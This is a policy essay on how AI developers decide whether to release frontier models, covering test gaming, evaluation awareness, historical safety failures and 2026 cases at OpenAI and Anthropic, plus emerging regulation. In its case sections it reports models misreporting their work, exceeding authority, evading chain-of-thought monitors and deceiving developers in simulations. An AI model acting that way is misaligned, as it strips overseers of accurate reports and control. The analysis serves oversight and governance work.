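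Outside testers can counter both lazy testing and tuning if they choose their own tests and decide how hard to try. But the developer controls their access and time, and a model may recognise their tests too. Their results may also conflict with the developer's, as Sequitur's did, and a developer that picks the more convenient result gains no credibility. The developer could promise beforehand to act on whichever result is more alarming, but this would cause more false alarms, since an outsider's mistake could then trigger the safeguards.

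More measures help only if they cover what the existing ones leave out. The English star ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, and managers still gamed them. The ambulance clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them there. Recording when that vehicle arrived would have exposed the wait. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

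A developer that uses several measures must also decide in advance how to combine them. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four thresholds for High capability in biology. A rule that rates a model High only if it exceeds all four would have cleared it, while a rule that rates a model High if it exceeds any one would not. The second rule is harder to game because a developer would have to push every score below its threshold.

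A developer can build in a safety margin by setting its threshold below the level it thinks is dangerous, or by counting doubtful answers as successes, as OpenAI does with refusals. Such margins protect against modest measurement errors.

Margins protect less well against people who adjust their behavior to meet a threshold, because they can adjust to the new threshold too. If the government had cut the ambulance target to seven minutes, the spike in recorded response times would probably have moved to seven. An ordinary margin also can't make up for weak testing. If a model solves 10 intrusion tasks with one attempt at each, it passes whether the threshold is 30 or 20, even if it would solve 45 with ten attempts at each.

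After cheating on US emissions tests, Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, together about $7,300 for each car. Whether a fine deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. If weak testing saves a developer 100 units and outsiders detect it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 1,000 units to deter it. If they detect it half the time, a fine just over 200 is enough, so spending money on inspection can deter weak testing as much as a larger fine.

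Penalizing bad results can make gaming worse, as the star ratings seem to have done, while penalizing weak testing gives the developer a reason to look harder. Precautionary designation does the latter without a fine, since a developer that made only one attempt at each intrusion task could not clear its model. But someone has to decide whether the testing was good enough, and if the developer decides, the penalty depends on its honesty.

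### Whether holistic judgment escapes

Executives who weigh all the evidence read many of the same scores, so gaming can mislead them too. If they know that testers tried each task only once, they can discount the low score, whereas the model would pass under a rule that sets only a pass mark. But they may not be told, and an executive who wants the release has little reason to ask. A rule that also specifies how much effort testers must make handles lazy testing better than either executive judgment or a pass mark alone.

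Of the ways to game a fixed criterion, tuning a model to the test is the one that case-by-case judgment handles best. OpenAI's staff could stop relying on SWE-bench Verified as soon as they concluded that its scores were no longer meaningful, while a criterion tied to that benchmark would have applied until someone amended it. But the same freedom lets executives set aside a sound test when they dislike the result.

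Without thresholds, a company has no reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed one, and Anthropic expects more honest reports as a result. But the company still benefits from a favourable verdict, so the pressure shifts to its overall judgment of the risk, which it makes largely by itself.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines case-by-case judgment as well as fixed criteria. Weighing more test results doesn't help if the model recognises most of the tests. Records of its ordinary work are better evidence because a model is less likely to change its behaviour to pass a check it doesn't know about. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on historical records of deaths would have identified him in 1988. They think that if he had known officials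 were using such a check, and what its threshold was, he would probably have kept his numbers below it.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a record of what it does while staff use it for real tasks. Either approach can use this record, and a fixed criterion could require a set period of internal use without a serious incident before any outside release. However, the company can collect the record only after it lets staff use the model, and that first release decision still depends on the tests.

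## When judgment becomes rationalization

Executives who can set aside a worthless test can also set aside a sound one because it would block a launch. In both cases, outsiders see an unfavorable result, a reason for discounting it, and a release. Post hoc rationalization means choosing the verdict first and then selecting or reinterpreting evidence to support it. Outsiders can't see whether the verdict came first, and people who rationalize usually believe the reasons they give, so outsiders have to rely on what the company wrote down and when it did so.

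### What a record can show

A reason carries more weight if the company committed to it before seeing the result. A developer that writes "we will not release this model if it misleads testers more often than the last one did" may have chosen a bad criterion, but it can't have invented the criterion to fit the outcome. A reason that first appears after the result may still be good, and outsiders can test it by asking whether the company would have accepted the same reason if it had favored the opposite decision. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on this test because the company followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk.

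A record of dissent shows whether anyone made the opposing argument and how the decision-makers replied. Unanimous approval of a difficult release may mean the question was easier than it looked, or that someone had doubts and didn't raise them.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and nobody can improve on that estimate before the launch date. The launch waits if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but goes ahead if the doubters have to show that it is dangerous. A company that shifts the burden during the review can therefore reverse the decision even though the estimate of the risk is the same.

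A few overrides towards release are weak evidence of bias, even if none favour caution. The fixed test in the earlier example missed 3 of 10 unsafe models and blocked 9 of 90 safe ones. Executives with perfect judgment would overrule it twelve times, nine times to release a model it had blocked and three times to block one it had passed. Three quarters of their overrides would favour release because most of the models are safe. If each override independently had a 75% chance of favouring release, five overrides would all favour release about 24% of the time, and twelve would do so about 3% of the time, so a long record with no overrides towards caution is much stronger evidence of bias.

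### Proving that it was unsafe to fly

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the joint below 53°F (12°C), its temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers disputed the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

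A contractor at such a review normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that this time the engineers had to prove that it was not safe to fly. They couldn't, because although the seals had leaked most on the coldest flight, they had also leaked on one of the warmest.

The commission found that the managers had looked at temperature only on the flights with O-ring trouble, which hid the pattern. Of all 24 earlier flights, 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above had trouble, and so did all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble is

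C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. The figure exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Even so, data that were available that night pointed strongly towards waiting.

This case also shows a risk in fixed criteria. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, when the existing criteria had served for 24 flights. He was right that none of them covered the temperature of the joint. When people treat criteria written in advance as a complete list, they can use them to dismiss a danger the list omits. A developer can avoid this by treating its criteria as minimum conditions that reviewers may tighten at any time but may not loosen once the results are in.

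In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less damning account of the managers, arguing that they hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had examined O-ring damage after each flight, found that the shuttle had survived, and accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, much of the record would have passed the checks on dates and reasons, because people had documented each step and justified it by the one before.

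According to the commission, the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against the launch in writing, or that its engineers still opposed it.

### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case.

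The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left more than two thirds of the hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the defence technology company that the Ministry of Defence had hired as independent adviser, for approving the work without checking it properly.

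The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were some evidence that it was safe. But a flying record is most informative about aircraft in the same condition doing the same job, and engineers had altered the Nimrod over those years while its parts aged. AI developers also rely on records of past use. Months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a reported disaster are fair evidence about that model's safety, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

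Haddon-Cave also found that when BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as complete, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state. A sceptical customer would have asked, but the people responsible for checking the safety case already believed its conclusion.

### Heart trials that named their outcomes first

A clinical trial usually measures several things, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick whichever one improved. Since 2000 they have been able to declare that outcome in advance on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and those running large trials have come under growing pressure to use it.

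*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

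Kaplan and Irvin claim only that registration and stricter reporting may have contributed to the fall. They checked some rival explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results. But they compared two periods, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. The sample is also small and comes from one funder.

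Another result suggests that registration contributed to the lower success rate. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate could have been close to the earlier 57%.

Registration let readers tell which result researchers had set out to test and which they had found along the way, and researchers could still report the other benefits. A release report that covers dozens of tests will nearly always contain some favourable results, meaning low scores on dangerous abilities or high scores on safeguards. If the developer lists beforehand the results it will treat as decisive, readers can tell those apart from the rest, and the developer can still discuss everything else it finds.

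### Formulas against experts

Even honest experts may weigh evidence badly. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones made by a formula or fixed procedure. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were substantially more accurate in 8. On average the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they could use interviews.

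These results favour fixed rules where the rule makers have many past cases with known outcomes. Frontier developers have no comparable record for catastrophes. Suppose they have made 50 releases without a catastrophe. A rule that approved every model would have the same perfect record as one that approved only harmless models. By the calculation engineers use for safety valves, 50 releases without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 6% per release, which is far too high to be reassuring. Nobody can use that record to fit a formula or score the judgment of a panel of executives.

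Part of the finding may still apply to release decisions. Developers could test formulas and panels on events frequent enough to measure accuracy, such as whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within a month of release, or whether a model will exceed its authority during internal use. If a panel forecasts these badly, there is little reason to trust it about rarer harms. The experts in most of Grove's studies also had no large stake in the answer, but executives deciding on a launch do, so the comparison probably makes executives' judgment look better than it is.

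The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, described when people should overrule a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, a developer that finds the answer to a test hidden in a variable name should ignore the score, even if the release rule depends on it. But experts who may overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A company can limit this by recording which fact was decisive and whether anyone looked equally hard for facts that would have counted against release.

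### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous sentence

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Critics, led by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that the company had skipped them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the requirement as applying only to models with High cyber ability that could also work alone over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that it could.

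The reading is reasonable, because a model that can find software flaws but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to carry out an attack on its own. OpenAI may well have meant this when it wrote the framework. But nobody outside the company could have known that, and the narrower meaning became public with a model that complied only under that reading. Lawyers interpret an unclear term in a contract against the party that drafted it. If developers accepted the same rule for their frameworks, they would have to apply the stricter reading to the current model and publish the clarification for the next one.

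The burden of proof also shifted within a single decision. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out the ability, but left out the disputed safeguards because it had not seen enough evidence of autonomy. Under a fully precautionary approach, OpenAI would also have had to show that the model lacked autonomy before leaving out those safeguards.

None of this establishes that OpenAI chose the verdict first. But the company could have settled what the sentence meant at any time after April 2025, before any decision depended on it.

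### Why GPT-6.1 stayed in and GPT-6.2 went out

Seven months later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model would have gone into both ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model misreported its own actions and continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

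Jain described a trade-off between laziness and overstepping authority. A model that keeps stopping to ask is lazy and not much use, and GPT-6.1 had improved on this. But in a statement reported in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. She called the bar for models that go to users "extremely high". OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where most of its recent incidents had happened.

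GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's shares began trading, as Bloomberg (2026) noted. In its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks with tools. But it was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI had also seen it become easier to jailbreak, and in response adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

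OpenAI did not cite any of the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework as its reason for holding back GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2, which exceeded more of those thresholds than any model it had released before. OpenAI has not published a criterion that clearly leads to both decisions.

A rule that no release may be worse than its predecessor would explain the first decision, but it would also have blocked GPT-6.2. Failing to mention an obstacle is close to the fault in GPT-6.1, which did not always tell users what it had done. Such a rule would also be impractical. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck alone. A model exactly as safe as its predecessor would then show at least one decline

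1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of the time. Some regressions in a long system card are therefore to be expected, and critics who treat each one as proof of lower standards ask too much. Executives can use the same argument to wave away the one that matters, though, unless somebody has named the decisive tests beforehand.

A looser rule fits both decisions better. OpenAI may require a new model to behave about as well overall as the previous release, given the safeguards around it. GPT-6.1 was clearly worse on two important counts. GPT-6.2 was about level on most tests, and OpenAI says its safeguards are the company's strongest yet, including wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tighter limits on who can use its less restricted versions. A release decision covers both the model and its safeguards, so better safeguards can properly make up for a slightly worse model.

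That rule depends on the previous release having been acceptable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, the day the cancellation became public. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, invented identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but the institute's researchers still found the behaviour concerning. Matching GPT-6 Astra is therefore not obviously a high standard.

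It is easy to find a rule that fits two past decisions, but a different rule might fit them just as well. OpenAI could have removed this doubt in the weeks between its two decisions. It had just told the public that it withheld a model for misleading users and exceeding its authority, and it could have named the tests behind that finding, published the scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, and said how far GPT-6.2 could fall short. Courts do something similar when they treat the reasons for one judgment as binding on the next. A developer that prefers case-by-case judgment need not write its criteria years ahead, but its first few decisions should help outsiders predict the next.

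The cancellation was still a real restriction. It came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for making the decision loudly. But a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and OpenAI plans to reuse the same base model after finding out what went wrong and retraining it. Commercial and safety reasons both favored cancelling, at least in part, so the case is weak evidence of which OpenAI would put first if they conflicted.

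### Anthropic's hold

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

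Several news reports conflated this release hold with Anthropic's delay in starting to train its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The training delay lasts at least six weeks, while the release hold has no end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. The hold is the one relevant to release decisions, because it concerns models that already exist and that Anthropic could sell.

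Anthropic chose its own reason for the hold and did not say that any clause of its policy required it. Under fixed criteria, a model would have waited only if it had failed a stated test of the classifiers, and Anthropic's policy contains no such test. Here the flexibility of the 2026 policy led to more caution than its text required. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos, its most powerful line of models, for four months.

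A critic's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders can't check any of this, because they never saw the original date for the training run and won't see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also released new versions of two of its main models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it still had new products to sell, whatever it was holding back.

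The same post contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, told investors that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic evidently didn't invent this delay for the essay, although the critic sees one fact repackaged for two audiences. The prospectus was filed five weeks before the essay, and a false statement in it would expose the company to legal liability. No comparable evidence shows when the release hold took place.

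The announcement does not seem to have hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the caution. Amodei calls the delays costly. This is plausible for the four-month Mythos delay, during which he says Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months, but it is harder to judge for the latest hold.

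The safety benefit is also uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. His estimate does not cover the release hold, which is meant to stop misuse of finished models. A hold that ends with better classifiers could prevent real harm even if it delays no capability.

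### Whether the decisions lean one way

Some of the best-known decisions since 2025 went towards caution and some towards release.

| Decision | Outcome | Written criterion | What the company did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards | Show that the model is below the threshold | Applied it, though unsure that the model was over |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Release | The same, for automated AI research | Accepted a staff survey once its tests had saturated |
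| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Release | Extra safeguards at High, in disputed words | Chose the narrower reading |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | General release held back | Apparently none | Acted by choice |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Designated Critical, with restricted access | A threshold in loose words | Applied it, at a cost to itself |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld | A bar that OpenAI described only in words | Found the model below it |
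| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Release | Unclear | Accepted some regressions |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | General release on hold | A standard that Anthropic has not published | Found its classifiers below it |

Five of the eight decisions restricted the company, so judgment does not always favour release. The record is more worrying in the four cases where a written requirement applied and the company had to interpret doubtful evidence or wording. Anthropic resolved the doubt towards caution for Opus 4, when it had prepared the safeguards beforehand, and OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex resolved it in favour of releasing without the full requirement. Neither company had the full requirement ready and documented in those two cases, which suggests that readiness is related to how companies resolve doubt, though four cases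 can't establish this.

On a strict count, only the two releases come close to overriding a written criterion, so both near-overrides favoured release. If honest overrides favoured release three times in four, two out of two would do so 56% of the time. The three voluntary holds could fairly count as overrides too, since each company stopped a model that no published rule clearly forbade, and the tally would then be three to two for caution. The record is too short, and "override" too loosely defined, for the tally to settle anything.

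The sample is also skewed in ways that are hard to correct. Companies have reason to publicise holds and watchdogs to publicise lapses, but neither reports the models that teams retrained before anyone proposed a release, or the doubtful scores that nobody wrote down. The holds were also temporary, at least for the model lines concerned. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6.1 on sale within two months. A temporary hold can reduce risk if the developer fixes the fault in the meantime, but GPT-6.2's record on that is mixed.

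Dissent could fill some of these gaps, but it reaches the public mainly through reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between what the systems can do and what people can control was widening. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the problems are fixable, some want to keep future models for internal use only, and some want training to stop. Insiders worry that training by reward teaches models to game their tests, and that the most advanced models give misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some also fear that executives will put profit first.

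Anonymous complaints are poor evidence about any one decision, because readers can't tell how many colleagues disagree with them or whether the executives had a good answer. They do show that some staff may have opposed a release even if no dissent was published. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when doing so is costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

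A dissent filed before a release, along with the reply to it, would be more useful than either the complaints or the assurances. Outsiders could check it later, whether or not something went wrong, and see who had judged better. Over enough releases, this would give the judges a track record like the one the formulas in Grove's studies had, which no developer's executives have yet. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about blocking a model are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is so primitive, and he would rather governments made them than companies.

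The same question applies beyond any single model. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if he were wrong. The promise doesn't specify what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop. Thiokol's managers would presumably also have said that they would stop a launch they believed was unsafe. Anthropic could make its promise easier to check by writing down, before it trains its next model, a few results that would change Amodei's mind.

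## Who can hold a developer to its criteria

If Anthropic wrote down the results that would make it stop, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise. But Anthropic could also rewrite the list when one of those results occurred. A developer that owns its framework can release itself from a commitment almost as freely as a person can release himself from a promise made only to himself. Anthropic did not need a regulator's consent when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

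How firmly a criterion binds a developer depends on who sets it, who judges whether a model meets it, and who may amend it. At the highest integrity levels, safety engineers need a separate organisation to agree to their plan before the test. AI developers mostly do all three themselves, within the limits of a few laws and codes. Several proposals from autumn 2026 would give some of this power to others.

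A notice period can make it pointless for a developer to weaken its criteria, even if amendments are allowed. Suppose a model fails a criterion and the missing safeguards would take 13 weeks to build. If the company can rewrite the criterion overnight, it can release the model 13 weeks sooner. If a new version takes effect only 8 weeks after publication, the company gains just 5 weeks, and critics have those 8 weeks to challenge the change. With a notice period of 13 weeks or more, the company gains no time and may as well build the safeguards. The drawback is that the notice period also delays corrections to bad rules, such as one that blocks a harmless model.

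### What the European code fixes

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. To help show that it meets them, a developer can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office, which assesses compliance for the EU, could still object to a signatory that had followed every measure.

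artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives the wording of the central clause, Commitment 4. Signatories commit to specifying acceptance criteria, determining whether the risks are acceptable, and "deciding whether or not to proceed" on that basis. The decision covers development and use as well as release. Of the five parts of a criterion, the code fixes the outline of each and leaves most of the content to the developer.

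| Part | Fixed by the code | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Risk tiers based on capabilities, and a list of risks that every signatory must assess | Which capabilities define each tier |
| Test procedure | A full assessment before the model goes on the market, and lighter tests throughout its life | When the lighter tests take place |
| Pass mark | The developer must have one and justify it | Where it lies |
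| Consequence | If the risk is unacceptable, more safeguards and a new assessment | Which safeguards each tier requires |
| Rule for amendment | A version number, a date and reasons, with the full text sent to the AI Office within five business days | Whether and when to amend |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that developers can choose how much risk to accept but can't flexibly adjust that level ahead of a deployment decision. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats the tiers as a commitment in advance. This holds only for a developer that leaves its framework unchanged, because the code lets signatories update their frameworks "as appropriate". The code's only deadline tied to a release requires the developer to have confirmed its framework two weeks before the model goes on the market. Even if that deadline also applies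 to an amended framework, a developer that needs 13 weeks to build safeguards would save 11 weeks by amending its framework instead.

The developer would have to give a reason, though, and the AI Office would have grounds to reject a bad one. A framework has to be "state-of-the-art" and remain so after every update. A developer that drops a protection its competitors still have would struggle to meet that standard. But if the competitors all drop it too, the standard may fall, much as the baseline rises when developers measure marginal risk against one another's models.

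Two other duties may matter more in practice. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached, which gives them a reason to start on safeguards early. They must also assess their own compliance at least once a year after a release, and list and explain any departures from the framework. Anthropic published such a list voluntarily in 2024. Under the code, the public sees only summaries of the frameworks and model reports. Each developer must also say whether, apart from independent evaluations, governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but it may answer that they don't.

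### Trust but verify

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives developers more discretion. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on developers to design and implement their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later, since policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait.

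Under this design, a developer that truthfully described weak safeguards would face less legal risk than one that described its safeguards falsely, so promising little would be safer. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use. A more charitable reading is that a company exposed to legal action over every ambitious goal would soon stop publishing such goals. On either reading, the state is checking the document that the company wrote with enforcement in mind.

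Vague wording also makes it harder to hold a developer to its criteria. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read one ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework, and an official checking compliance would face the same ambiguity. The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California has to make early in implementation, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. So a year after the law passed, California was still settling questions that determine how much there is to enforce.

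New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, New York in the RAISE Act and Illinois in SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed all three measures, but that Amodei decided in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they go into service.

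### Standards that only the government can read

The federal government already reviews frontier models, but participation is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. Neither the administration nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even confirm that the company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

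Secrecy makes it harder to tune a model to a test, but a company that has been through a review presumably knows more about the standards than anyone else outside the government. Secrecy mostly affects people who might object that the standards are too low. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework for a similar reason.

An unpublished criterion doesn't bind the government either. Officials could hold one company to a strict standard and its rival to a lenient one, and neither company could prove it. The danger is limited for now because developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary review. If the reviews became compulsory while the criteria stayed unpublished, the government would have the wide discretion that critics object to in Anthropic's policy, with even less explanation.

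Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, went to court instead, asking in September for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, as Mowshowitz reports. His motion relied partly on OpenAI's own warnings that AI could threaten human survival. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit, and some commentators doubt that it does, on free speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. A judge who granted the order would halt development before it was settled what counts as adequate guardrails, and would leave that decision to someone else.

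### A billion dollars or fifty people

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

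A legislature can sensibly fix a level of harm years before a model exists, since 50 deaths will be as bad in 2030 as they are now. But the reported test has no figure for likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of enabling one that kills 100,000. The expected deaths are 0.001 a year for the first and 10,000 for the second, yet either attack would kill more than the limit of 50. The test could distinguish the two models only by the word "imminent", which someone would have to interpret.

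A judge would decide whether a model could be blocked. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and no other part of the government could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is dangerous. If the judge blocked only models that were more likely than not to be unsafe, a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe would be released. Using the earlier losses of 20 units for releasing an unsafe model and 1 for blocking a safe one, the expected loss would be 6 units from releasing it and 0.7 from blocking it.

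Companies that have dealt with a secret testing framework might reasonably want a court to decide, because a judge normally gives reasons in public and doesn't answer to the president. But the threshold for going to court is so high that the government could seldom do so before harm was close.

The draft is also loose about who does the testing. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result and try another evaluator, but the developer could still hire a lenient one from the start.

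Critics of Anthropic's draft preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Writing in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that the draft was weaker because it had no standards or licences for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The laws Anthropic had supported covered much the same subjects. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

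Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had been promoting since June. But the June framework, as The Decoder describes it, called for an agency that could block a model posing unacceptable risk, without requiring that the harm be imminent. By that account, the bill is considerably weaker because it adds that requirement.

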